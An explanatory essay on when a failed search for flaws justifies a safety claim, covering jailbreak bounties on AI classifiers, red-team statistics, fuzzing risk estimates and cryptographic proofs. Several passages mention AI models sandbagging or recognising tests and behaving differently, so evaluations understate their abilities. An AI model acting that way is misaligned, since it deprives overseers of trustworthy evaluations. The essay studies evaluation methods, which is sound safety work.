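# When an adversary's failure to find a flaw justifies a safety claim

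## What does it mean to argue from an adversary's failure?

Many claims that a system is safe are based on a capable searcher having looked for a dangerous flaw and found none. The system might be a cipher, a computer program or an AI model. The searcher is usually called the *adversary*, which here means any person, program or AI model that looks for flaws in a system. An adversary's strength is its chance of finding a flaw if one exists. A *null result* is a search that finds no flaw. Cryptographers have reasoned from null results for decades, and AI companies now rely on them when they decide whether to release a model.

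Claude Fable 5 is a recent example. Anthropic released this AI model on June 9, 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect potentially dangerous requests, such as those about hacking or biology, and hand them to a weaker model. People try to get past such safeguards with *jailbreaks*, unusual ways of prompting a model. Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour at once. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Outside organisations that Anthropic engaged to attack the classifiers had not found one for long tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had "made progress towards one" in a brief first attempt.

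Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access for all users, found that weaker models could do the same things, and classed the bypass as minor. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and access was restored on July 1. As of June 30, no universal jailbreak had been found.

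The null result of June 9 still stood at the end of the month, although someone had bypassed the safeguards by then. The two facts are compatible because the bounty result concerned universal jailbreaks and the Amazon method was narrow. SC Media, a trade publication, reported that those 1,000 hours yielded "a handful of successful jailbreaks". But anyone who took the launch announcement to mean that the safeguards had no flaws was proved wrong within three days. The conclusion a careful reader could have drawn depends on how the argument works and which claim it is meant to support.

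### From proof to probability

In its cleanest form the argument is a deduction:

1. If the system had a flaw, this adversary would find it.
2. This adversary found none.
3. Therefore the system has no flaw.

The argument is a valid *modus tollens*, so its soundness depends on the first premise. That premise is true by definition for an optimal adversary, one that finds a flaw whenever a flaw exists, but it is difficult to show that any actual searcher is optimal.

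Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, gave the standard reason for doubt at a NATO conference on software in Rome in 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." The remark appears in the conference report *Software Engineering Techniques*, edited by Buxton and Randell (1970), and Dijkstra repeated it more sharply in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1972). A program that passes a million tests may still fail on an input nobody tried. The online essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra granted an exception for functions with finitely many inputs, because a tester can try them all. A tester who does so is an optimal adversary, and finding no failure proves that the function has no bugs. Nobody can test a language model this way. If a model reads text in units drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^100 possible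 prompts only twenty units long.

In practice, then, the adversary is merely strong, and the argument becomes:

1. If the system had a flaw of this kind, this adversary would probably have found it.
2. This adversary found none.
3. Therefore the system probably has no flaw of this kind.

This seemingly modest weakening makes the deduction invalid. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, in *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)* (1994), discussed an argument of the same form: if a person is American, that person is probably not a member of Congress; this person is a member of Congress; therefore this person is probably not American. Both premises are true and the conclusion is absurd. This form of argument leaves out how well the alternative explains the result and how likely each possibility was beforehand. When an adversary finds no flaw, the alternative is that the system is sound, and this explains the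 result well because a sound system will yield a null result nearly every time. The problem is the prior likelihood. If almost every program of a certain size ships with bugs, a good tester who finds nothing may well have missed one.

In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and later work, the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if it would very probably have produced a result at odds with the claim, had the claim been false. Passing a severe test is evidence for the claim, but passing an easy one is almost none, even if the result fits the claim neatly. Dijkstra's remark still holds, since passing doesn't prove the claim, but it is a much weaker objection because a null result can be evidence.

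Mayo assigns probabilities to the performance of the test but not to the claim itself. Bayesian critics, including Colin Howson, objected that an initially very unlikely claim can pass a severe test and remain unlikely. The objection has some force for safety decisions, because whoever approves a release has to weigh the chance that a flaw is present. Even so, Mayo's criterion identifies the right question about any null result, which is how likely the search would have been to find the flaw if the system had it. This probability, for a given search and a given kind of flaw, is the search's *detection power*. A figure like 1,000 hours measures effort, which is only a rough proxy for detection power.

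### Three different claims

People who cite a null result often slide between three conclusions.

The *absence claim* is that no flaw exists, meaning that no input makes the system misbehave in the specified way. The *budget claim* is that no adversary with a stated amount of money, time, computing power and access can find such an input, except with a small probability. The *rate claim* is that such inputs make up less than a stated fraction of those the system receives in use.

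If the absence claim is true, so are the others, but the reverse inferences fail. A flaw may exist where no feasible search would reach it, which would make the budget claim true and the absence claim false. A very low rate is little evidence about budgets, because a flaw that ordinary users would hit once in a billion requests may be easy to find for someone looking for it. A budget claim can partly support a rate claim, because an adversary who can imitate ordinary traffic and send enough of it will encounter any flaw that is common there.

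Anthropic made a budget claim for Fable 5, not an absence claim. Its announcement said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was "likely impossible" and that the aim was to make them slow and costly enough for the company to catch them before anyone used them at scale. It also reported a test in which the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, and noted that nobody in the test was trying to evade the safeguards. The result is therefore decent evidence about how often undisguised requests of that sort get through, but hardly any evidence about what a determined attacker would need to spend.

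Some testers now measure directly how much money an attacker would need. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Their resistance shows only that FAR.AI's methods failed with the effort it made, and a richer or cleverer team might do better.

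Finally, most regulators would want a claim about risk in use. This is the kind of claim usually made by a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Six British industries already use safety cases, and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI. Its version has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. A null result can be only one premise in such a case. To get from "our testers found no way through" to a probability of catastrophe, the developer also has to say how many people will attack the system, how skilled they are, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

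### What the argument needs

Six conditions stand between a null result and any of these claims.

The search must have *detection power* against the flaws that matter. This depends heavily on whether it included *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. One of Anthropic's partners found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message request about cyberattacks, even when the partner used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Developers can read about public techniques as easily as attackers can, so this result is weak evidence of what someone might achieve after studying Fable 5's own classifiers.

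Testers also need good *elicitation* when a model does the attacking, or when the feared flaw is a dangerous ability of the model under test. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that bring out the model's full ability. Clymer and colleagues treat good elicitation as a separate premise in their argument. They hold that a model's failure at a dangerous task shows inability only if the failure persists after testers have trained the model to do that task, and only if such training reliably works.

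The adversary has to make an *honest effort*. A human tester might keep a valuable discovery to sell elsewhere, and a model might *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on a test or task. Tests may misrepresent a model even if it has no bad intent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

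The adversary, or whoever reviews the findings, must also be able to *recognise* a flaw, and people can disagree about what counts as one. When a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information, as Kovacs reported for the trade publication SecurityWeek. The industry has no agreed scale for such disputes. Anthropic has drafted one with five bands, from "None" to "Critical", and a worked example in the draft shows that the same model behaviour can be rated differently at different times. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a software vulnerability, would have been rated severe in December 2021, when, the example assumes, no other tool could find it. The same output today would be rated as giving an attacker no gain, since every scanner detects Log4Shell.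 How a flaw is defined also determines what a null result rules out. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic said that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which leaves open the possibility of jailbreaks in every lower band.

*Coverage* means that the test resembles the conditions of use. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways it may not. Users may collectively put far more effort into finding jailbreaks than the evaluators did, and some catastrophic inputs may be too rare to appear in any evaluation but still come up eventually in a large deployment.

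The last condition is that the *system does not change* after the test. Sharma and colleagues (2025), *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes an early version of the kind of safeguard later used in Fable 5. No attacker found a universal jailbreak in more than an estimated 3,000 hours, but the system they attacked was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that an updated version fixed most of these problems and was about as robust on synthetic evaluations, which use artificially generated attacks. The 3,000 hours were spent on the prototype, so they support a safety claim about the updated version only as far as one trusts the synthetic tests to substitute for human attackers. The same problem applies to Fable 5, because Anthropic has since supplemented the classifiers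 that the bounty hunters tested. The new classifier is presumably an improvement, but it still needs to be tested itself.

### Who does the searching

Which of these conditions is likeliest to give way depends on who plays the adversary.

In cryptography, the adversaries are mathematicians all over the world who win reputations by breaking schemes and have had decades to do it. Effort and recognition are seldom in doubt, because anyone can check a claimed break. But nobody can measure detection power, the chance that these mathematicians would have found a flaw by now if there were one.

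AI safety researchers have proposed *debate* as a way to check answers that are too hard for a human to check alone. Two AI models argue before a judge, and each tries to expose errors in the other's case. Detection power is again the worry, since an argument may contain an error that the opponent cannot feasibly locate. In adversarial training, the adversary is an algorithm that generates attacks, and developers train the model to withstand them. The algorithm can test millions of inputs, but it searches only the kinds its designers specified, so its weakness is coverage.

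A company that wants to test a safeguard before release uses a *red team*, people or programs that attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. The team has limited time to attack a defence that the public will then attack for months. Clymer and colleagues concede that such a team will not think of everything, and ask instead that it be "sufficiently competitive" with the people it stands in for. The team's failure to find a flaw is therefore an argument for a budget claim. Automation increases the effort a team can put into the search. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined expert humans and external testers with an automatic search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor.

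In tests of dangerous capabilities, evaluators search for something the model can do, and they depend on the model to show it. Elicitation and honest effort are therefore the conditions most open to doubt. Audits that look for hidden goals in a model have the same dependence, as do evaluations in which an AI model plays a saboteur to test its developer's safeguards. If that model is clumsy or holds back, the safeguards will look better than they are, and running the test for longer will not reveal the mistake.

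## How much evidence does a failed search carry?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, converts detection power into a change of belief. Let *q* be the chance that a system has a flaw before anyone searches it, and let *d* be the detection power of the search. Assume the adversary never raises a false alarm, so a sound system always yields a null result. A flawed system yields one with probability 1 − *d*. After a null result, the chance of a flaw is therefore

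*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)]

If 200 of 1,000 systems have a flaw, an adversary with 90% detection power will miss it in 20 of them. The adversary will also find nothing in the 800 systems without a flaw, so 20 of the 820 null results will be wrong. A null result therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 2.4%. An adversary with 30% power would miss 140 of the 200 flaws, so a null result would lower the chance only to about 15% (140 in 940).

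The calculation is easier to repeat with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and each null result multiplies the odds by 1 − *d*. Five null results at 90% power multiply the odds by 0.1 five times, which leaves a chance of about 2.5 in a million.

Hardly any real search could justify that last figure, because multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the five runs are independent, meaning that a miss in one doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. If there is a 25% chance that the adversary is holding back in every run, as some AI models have done in experiments, and otherwise it never holds back, the chance of missing a flaw in one run is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 32.5%. One null result then lowers the chance of a flaw to about 7.5%. The chance of missing it in all five runs is still just over 25%, so five null results lower the chance of a flaw only to about 5.9%, and more runs would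 barely lower it further. If the runs share a cause of failure that has probability *h*, repetition can never multiply the odds of a flaw by less than *h*.

The failures can also share a cause other than bad faith. If the adversary's method cannot reveal a quarter of the possible flaws, the numbers are the same. The remedy is to bring in a different adversary. A single failed run by an honest newcomer who doesn't share the first adversary's problem would lower the chance of a flaw from 5.9% to about 4.2%, even with a power of only 30%.

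*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out a similar effect for police line-ups. It assumes even odds that the suspect is guilty, and a 1% chance that the line-up is so biased that nearly every witness would pick the suspect, guilty or not. On those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Beyond a few witnesses, further agreement lowers that probability, because an unbiased line-up should produce some disagreement. In the experiment the paper relies on, witnesses failed to pick out the real culprit 48% of the time.

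Null results don't usually backfire like this, since a search of a sound system should find nothing. But they could where a competent search nearly always finds something minor. A red team that reports no findings at all on a large, complicated product may not have looked very hard.

### What a clean run of prompts rules out

So far the flaw has been either present or absent, but testers who send a model a list of prompts and count the harmful answers usually want to know the rate of harm. Suppose each prompt independently has probability *p* of drawing a harmful answer. The chance of *n* harmless answers in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3,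 so the limit is close to 3/*n*.

Medical researchers know this shortcut as the *rule of three*. If none of 300 patients suffered a certain side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1 in 100. "95% confident" means that any higher rate would have produced at least one case at least 95% of the time, so the rule is a numerical version of Mayo's severity criterion. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, readers of a trial that reports no adverse events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients, so it doesn't correct for side effects, such as headaches, that go unrecorded because nobody asks about them.

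*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of language models. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, its harm rate is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. That limit still allows more than 5,000 harmful answers per million similar requests.

Kaur also ran the calculation in reverse to find how many prompts a tester needs to keep the chance of missing a model with a given harm rate below 5%.

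| True harm rate | Prompts needed | Chance that 520 prompts show no harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% |

Seven of the eight test suites that Kaur audited are large enough to test for a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough to test for 1 in 1,000, since the biggest has 2,100 prompts.

These figures overstate the evidence from real test suites, because authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will tend to refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

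The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the suites were designed to resemble the requests of real attackers, and the comparison didn't measure how closely they do. Kaur knew of no large public collection of such requests.

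### Why one campaign is one trial

A tester may also want to know how far a clean result should shift someone's opinion. Kaur's name for the upper limit is the *evidential ceiling*: the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. In Kaur's main example the acceptable harm rate is half the elevated one. If *p*ᵤ is the elevated rate and *p*ₛ the acceptable one, a clean run of *n* prompts multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

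[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

With 520 prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, this factor is 0.77. Someone who initially put the chance of elevated risk at 20% would lower it to about 16%.

How far a clean run must shift the odds depends on the stakes. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. A clean run then has to cut the odds of the elevated rate a hundredfold to justify release. That takes 915 prompts if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Once the elevated rate drops below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean run of 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds. Kaur concludes that for harms that rare, developers should stop building larger test suites and rely on other kinds of evidence.

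Kaur defends such suites partly by claiming that, at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. This is a weaker point than it sounds. A model with that rate should produce about five harms in 520 prompts, so a tester who sees only one already has some reason to think the model safer, and seeing none is naturally stronger evidence of the same thing.

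The formula assumes a fixed list of prompts, but a skilled attacker chooses each attempt based on the last. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attempts are not independent. A mistaken idea about the system at the start can spoil everything that follows. To get a second trial, the testers have to start again with a different attacker, or a different random seed if the attacker is a program, and carry nothing over from the first campaign. By this count, the 1,000 hours of the Fable 5 bug bounty contain at most as many trials as there were separate efforts, which can't be worked out from the published total of hours.

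One trial can still provide strong evidence. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). With success rates of 90% and 10%, this factor is one ninth, so one failed campaign lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 2.7%. A fixed test suite would need about 4,400 failed prompts to provide the same evidence if each prompt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 1 in 2,000 chance against an acceptable one.

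Suppose instead that the attackers still succeed against 90% of unacceptable models but also succeed against 85% of acceptable ones. They get something harmful out of nearly every model, so their occasional failures are mostly luck. One failed campaign lowers the suspicion only to about 14%. Even five failures lower it only to 3.2%, which is still higher than the level after one failure by the more discriminating attackers. If the two success rates are equal, a failure provides no evidence at all. A red team that reports a 90% success rate against unacceptable models therefore also needs to report its rate against acceptable ones before a reader can interpret its failures.

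The mathematics is elementary. The worked example uses Bayes' rule, and Kaur dates the bound behind the sample sizes to 1983 and claims no novelty for it. The inputs are less certain. Someone has to supply the prior chance of a flaw, and the 25% chance of holding back was invented for the example. Kaur's harm rates are also assumptions, since developers publish few estimates, and the campaign success rates are illustrative. Kaur also chose to compare a harm rate with half that rate. If the alternative were a model that never does harm, a clean run of 520 prompts would multiply the odds by 0.59 instead of 0.77.

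### Measuring detection power

The most important input is the search's detection power, which testers can at least try to measure using *positive controls*, systems known to contain a flaw. The proportion of these systems in which the search finds the flaw is an estimate of its detection power. For a test of dangerous abilities, the control would be a model known to have the ability. Kaur reports that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the ability, and argues that without this figure nobody can weigh a null result.

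Psychologists have long tested eyewitnesses this way. In the experiments that Gunn and colleagues used, people watched a staged crime and then tried to pick the culprit from a line-up. Line-ups that contained the culprit gave the rate of misses. When the culprit was absent, 80% of the witnesses still picked somebody. Searches for flaws also need both kinds of trial, because *q*₀ can only come from systems that are in fact acceptable. *q*₀ may be the harder number to get, since it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe enough.

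When no suitable flawed system exists, testers can make one by *seeding* flaws, which means planting them on purpose and counting how many the searchers find. If a team misses none of 20 planted flaws, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that its detection power against flaws of that kind is at least 86%, by the same calculation that underlies the rule of three.

Seeding most easily goes wrong when the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones. If a team finds 90% of planted flaws but would find only 30% of real ones, its managers will believe that a null result has reduced a 20% risk to 2.4% when the true figure is 15%. Such a gap is likely because people plant flaws they can imagine, whereas the real flaws in a mature system are those that earlier searchers missed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes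 this point about heavily audited software, where reviewers have already fixed almost all the trivial bugs and the remaining ones are hard to find almost by definition.

Old, documented flaws would be more realistic, but an AI model searching for them may simply reproduce them from its training data, which is partly why Carlini and colleagues turned to undiscovered bugs. If the system under test is an AI model, it may recognise the test and behave differently from the positive control, which would make the measured detection power too high.

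### Estimating what a search has missed

Two lines of research try to use data from a search to estimate what it has not found. The older one is about *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to the software under test and watches for crashes. For a long time, engineers had no principled way to interpret a week of fuzzing without a crash.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a method from ecology. If an ecologist catches 1,000 insects in a rainforest, and 30 of them belong to species that turned up only once, the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about 30 in 1,000, or 3%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, invented by Alan Turing and I. J. Good (*When To Stop Fuzzing*, in The Fuzzing Book). It uses the rare species already seen as a guide to the rarer ones still unseen.

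In fuzzing, each input corresponds to an insect and each piece of code it runs to a species. The *residual risk* is the probability that the next input will trigger a bug nobody has found. Böhme used the probability that the next input reaches a new species as an upper bound on this risk, and estimated that probability from the number of pieces of code that only one input had reached. When testers count only code as species, the bound depends on any input that triggers a new bug also running new code. The bound would not account for a bug that only certain unusual values trigger in code that harmless inputs have already run.

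The estimate also assumes that the fuzzer keeps drawing inputs from the same distribution. Most modern fuzzers are *greybox* fuzzers, which save any input that reaches new code and build later inputs from it, so they get better at finding bugs over time. Böhme's first tests with a greybox fuzzer, on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing, were still encouraging. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the older estimates put the risk far too low for greybox fuzzing, and that an engineer who relied on them might stop orders of magnitude too early.

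Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, then measured how large the errors were. A single input can reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once, which inflates the Good–Turing estimate, and their improved method accounts for this. For fuzzers that do not adapt, it usually predicted the chance of reaching new code quite well. The average error was 20% or less on three of eight programs, though on one it was nearly fivefold.

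Predicting actual bugs was much harder. On four programs with real bugs, the Good–Turing estimate of residual risk exceeded the true value by factors ranging from about 125 to more than 3,500, and the improved estimate exceeded it by factors of about 40 to 350. Overestimates like these can lead to extra testing, but they don't make the software look safer than it is. For greybox fuzzers, however, one existing method underestimated the chance of reaching new code by at least a factor of 100 on every program. Lee and Böhme picked the four buggy programs because a simple fuzzer could find their bugs within a day, so the experiment provides little evidence about accuracy for deeply hidden bugs.

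*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that fuzzing gives "little to no empirical evidence" about the vulnerabilities it has missed. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and a program's outputs are not statistically independent in the way that population estimates require. Counting pieces of code instead of crashes avoids the first problem, and Lee and Böhme reduced the second. But a bound that overshoots by a factor of 100 is still imprecise, and so far the scepticism is better justified for estimates that count bugs than for those that count code.

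Even an accurate estimate would describe only what the same fuzzer would find if it kept running. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explicitly limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to a rate claim by sampling users instead of machine-made inputs. If 5 of 1,000 encounters with bugs in a beta test involve a bug that nobody else met, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the chance that the next encounter involves an unknown bug. This bound holds only on average. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, the bound fell below the true value in 47% of samples of 25 encounters and in 11% of samples of 100. A developer who wants a guarantee for a particular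 release would need to add a margin.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a clean test of a language model than the rule of three allows. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a prompt that it refused once might succeed on the thousandth try. The paper therefore estimates each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a random answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Even if every answer in a test was harmless, some prompts may have a probability of 1 in 100 and others 1 in a billion, and the highest values give some indication of what a larger set of prompts would contain.

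To extrapolate, they convert each probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above *ψ* falls roughly linearly, as *aψ* + *b*. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score of the worst prompt among *n*, they extend the line to the score that only 1 prompt in *n* would exceed.

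Small probabilities matter when there are many attempts. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, even though no single prompt is useful to an attacker. Jones and colleagues found in their own data that the combined risk could be high even when every prompt was weak.

The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and up to 100,000 generated prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the average error was larger, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk. Most of these experiments measured the probability of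 one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt to the model. The method therefore supports a rate claim but only weakly supports a budget claim. It has also been checked only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, while a popular model answers billions of requests. Kaur calls testing beyond 100,000 prompts infeasible, but the largest prompt sets in these experiments were already that big, so a large developer may be able to test more. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a newer method that estimates the probability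 of severe behaviour under a stated distribution of prompts, even for models that outsiders can reach only through a paid interface. The researchers found that its estimates closely matched direct sampling wherever they could run both, but they did not validate its estimates for much rarer behaviour.

### Old software and a new adversary

An estimate based on old searches can't account for an adversary who searches in a new way. OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, had a bug for 27 years that would have let an attacker crash machines remotely. FFmpeg, a video-processing library used by nearly every major service that handles video, had a vulnerability for 16 years, although it is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz software of its type. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview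 found both after an opening instruction that essentially asked it to look for a security flaw.

Carlini and colleagues report that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the FFmpeg vulnerability. They did not consider it critical, because an attacker would struggle to do much with it beyond crashing the program. The model also reported thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical. Human experts checked 198 of its reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model for 89% of them.

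Reviewers and fuzzers had weaknesses in common, so repeating their searches of such software year after year did little to expose the flaws they were bad at finding. A Bayesian before 2026 should therefore not have treated each year as an independent null result and multiplied the odds of a serious flaw down to almost nothing. Those years supported a narrower claim, that people using the tools of the time were unlikely to find a serious flaw on a given budget. That claim may well have been true, but it became much less useful once a thousand runs of a new model over OpenBSD, costing under $20,000 in total, turned up a flaw that earlier searches had missed and several dozen other findings.

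According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic at first gave only roughly 50 organisations access to the new model. A company outside that group could have searched its own software with the best public tools, found nothing, and still have known little about what someone with the model would find.

The change was also abrupt. Carlini and colleagues had asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Only a month before that result was published, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

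## Why do cryptographers trust schemes that nobody has broken?

Any cipher in use might fall tomorrow to a method that nobody has tried. To deal with this risk, cryptographers have two tools that most software testers lack. They define in advance, in mathematical terms, what would count as a flaw, and they prove theorems that make failed attacks on an older, simpler problem count as evidence that a new scheme is secure. They developed both tools around 1980, notably in Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), which rigorously defined secure encryption.

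### Security as a game

Such a definition describes a game between an attacker and a referee, called the challenger. A standard game for encryption goes like this:

1. The challenger picks a secret key at random.
2. The attacker asks for encryptions of any messages it likes and sees the results.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The challenger tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it, and hands over the result.
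4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, and then guesses which message the challenger chose.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's *advantage*, the amount by which its chance of winning exceeds 1/2. The attacker can win without recovering the key or reading a whole message, for example if it can tell from the encrypted text whether a general ordered an attack or a retreat. There are similar games for other tasks, such as digital signatures, where the attacker sees signatures on messages of its choice and wins by forging a signature on any other message.

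A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length *n*, such as *n*^3. "Negligible" means that the advantage eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial, as 2^−*n* does. For a particular key size, cryptographers use specific numbers, for example that no attacker who performs at most 2^80 operations has an advantage above 2^−40.

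This is an unusually ambitious budget claim. The game limits what the attacker sees and how much it can compute, but not its method, so the word "every" includes attackers nobody has thought of. Testing cannot establish such a claim, because testers can only try the methods they know.

### How a reduction works

A *security reduction* gets around this by proving that any efficient attack on a scheme could be turned into an efficient solution of a problem believed to be hard. For example, one simple cipher uses a generator that stretches a short random key into a long string of bits that looks random. The sender flips each message bit where the string has a 1, and uses each key for only one message, so the attacker gets no sample encryptions under the same key. The problem believed to be hard is telling the generator's output from a truly random string.

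1. Suppose an attacker wins the game with probability 1/2 + *ε*.
2. Build a solver for the hard problem. The solver receives a string *w* and has to say whether it came from the generator. It takes the challenger's role, tosses a coin to choose one of the attacker's two messages, encrypts it with *w*, and lets the attacker guess.
3. If *w* is truly random, the encrypted text is equally random whichever message went in. The attacker is right exactly half the time.
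4. If *w* came from the generator, the attacker is playing the real game and is right with probability 1/2 + *ε*.
5. The solver answers "generator" whenever the attacker is right, and "random" otherwise. It therefore says "generator" more often, by *ε*, when that is the truth.

An efficient attacker with a non-negligible *ε* would thus give us an efficient solver. So if no efficient solver exists, no such attacker exists either. The proof uses the attacker as a black box, so the conclusion holds however the attacker works, including by methods that nobody has invented.

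In this example the solver does about the same work as the attacker and has the same advantage, so the reduction is *tight*. Many reductions are looser. Suppose recovering one secret key takes 2^128 operations, and a large service has 2^40 keys in use, about a trillion. An attacker succeeds by recovering any one of them. A solver trying to recover one particular key can hide it among 2^40 − 1 others that it generated itself, and run the attacker. The attacker cannot tell which key is the target, so it recovers the right one in only about 1 run in 2^40. If each run takes *T* operations, the solver needs about 2^40 × *T* operations in total. That total can't be less than 2^128, so the proof guarantees only that *T* is at least 2^88.

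In this case the loss is real, because an attacker who has the same message encrypted under every key can guess keys at random and compare each result with all 2^40 encryptions at once, and should find a match after about 2^88 guesses. *Another Look at Tightness* (Sanjit Chatterjee, Alfred Menezes and Palash Sarkar, 2011) describes attacks of this kind on message authentication. For many other loose reductions, nobody has found an attack that exploits the gap. Breaking the scheme may then take the full 2^128 operations, but the only evidence that it takes more than 2^88 is that people have tried to break the scheme itself and failed. A designer who wants the proof to cover the whole range has to start from a problem that takes 2^168 operations, which usually means larger keys and slower software.

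### What the proofs rest on

Even a tight reduction proves only that a scheme is secure if the underlying problem is hard. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard for every efficient program. Such a proof would also establish P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. The main evidence for hardness is that capable people have attacked these problems for years without success. Trust in the scheme therefore still depends on an argument from failure, applied to the underlying problem instead of the scheme itself.

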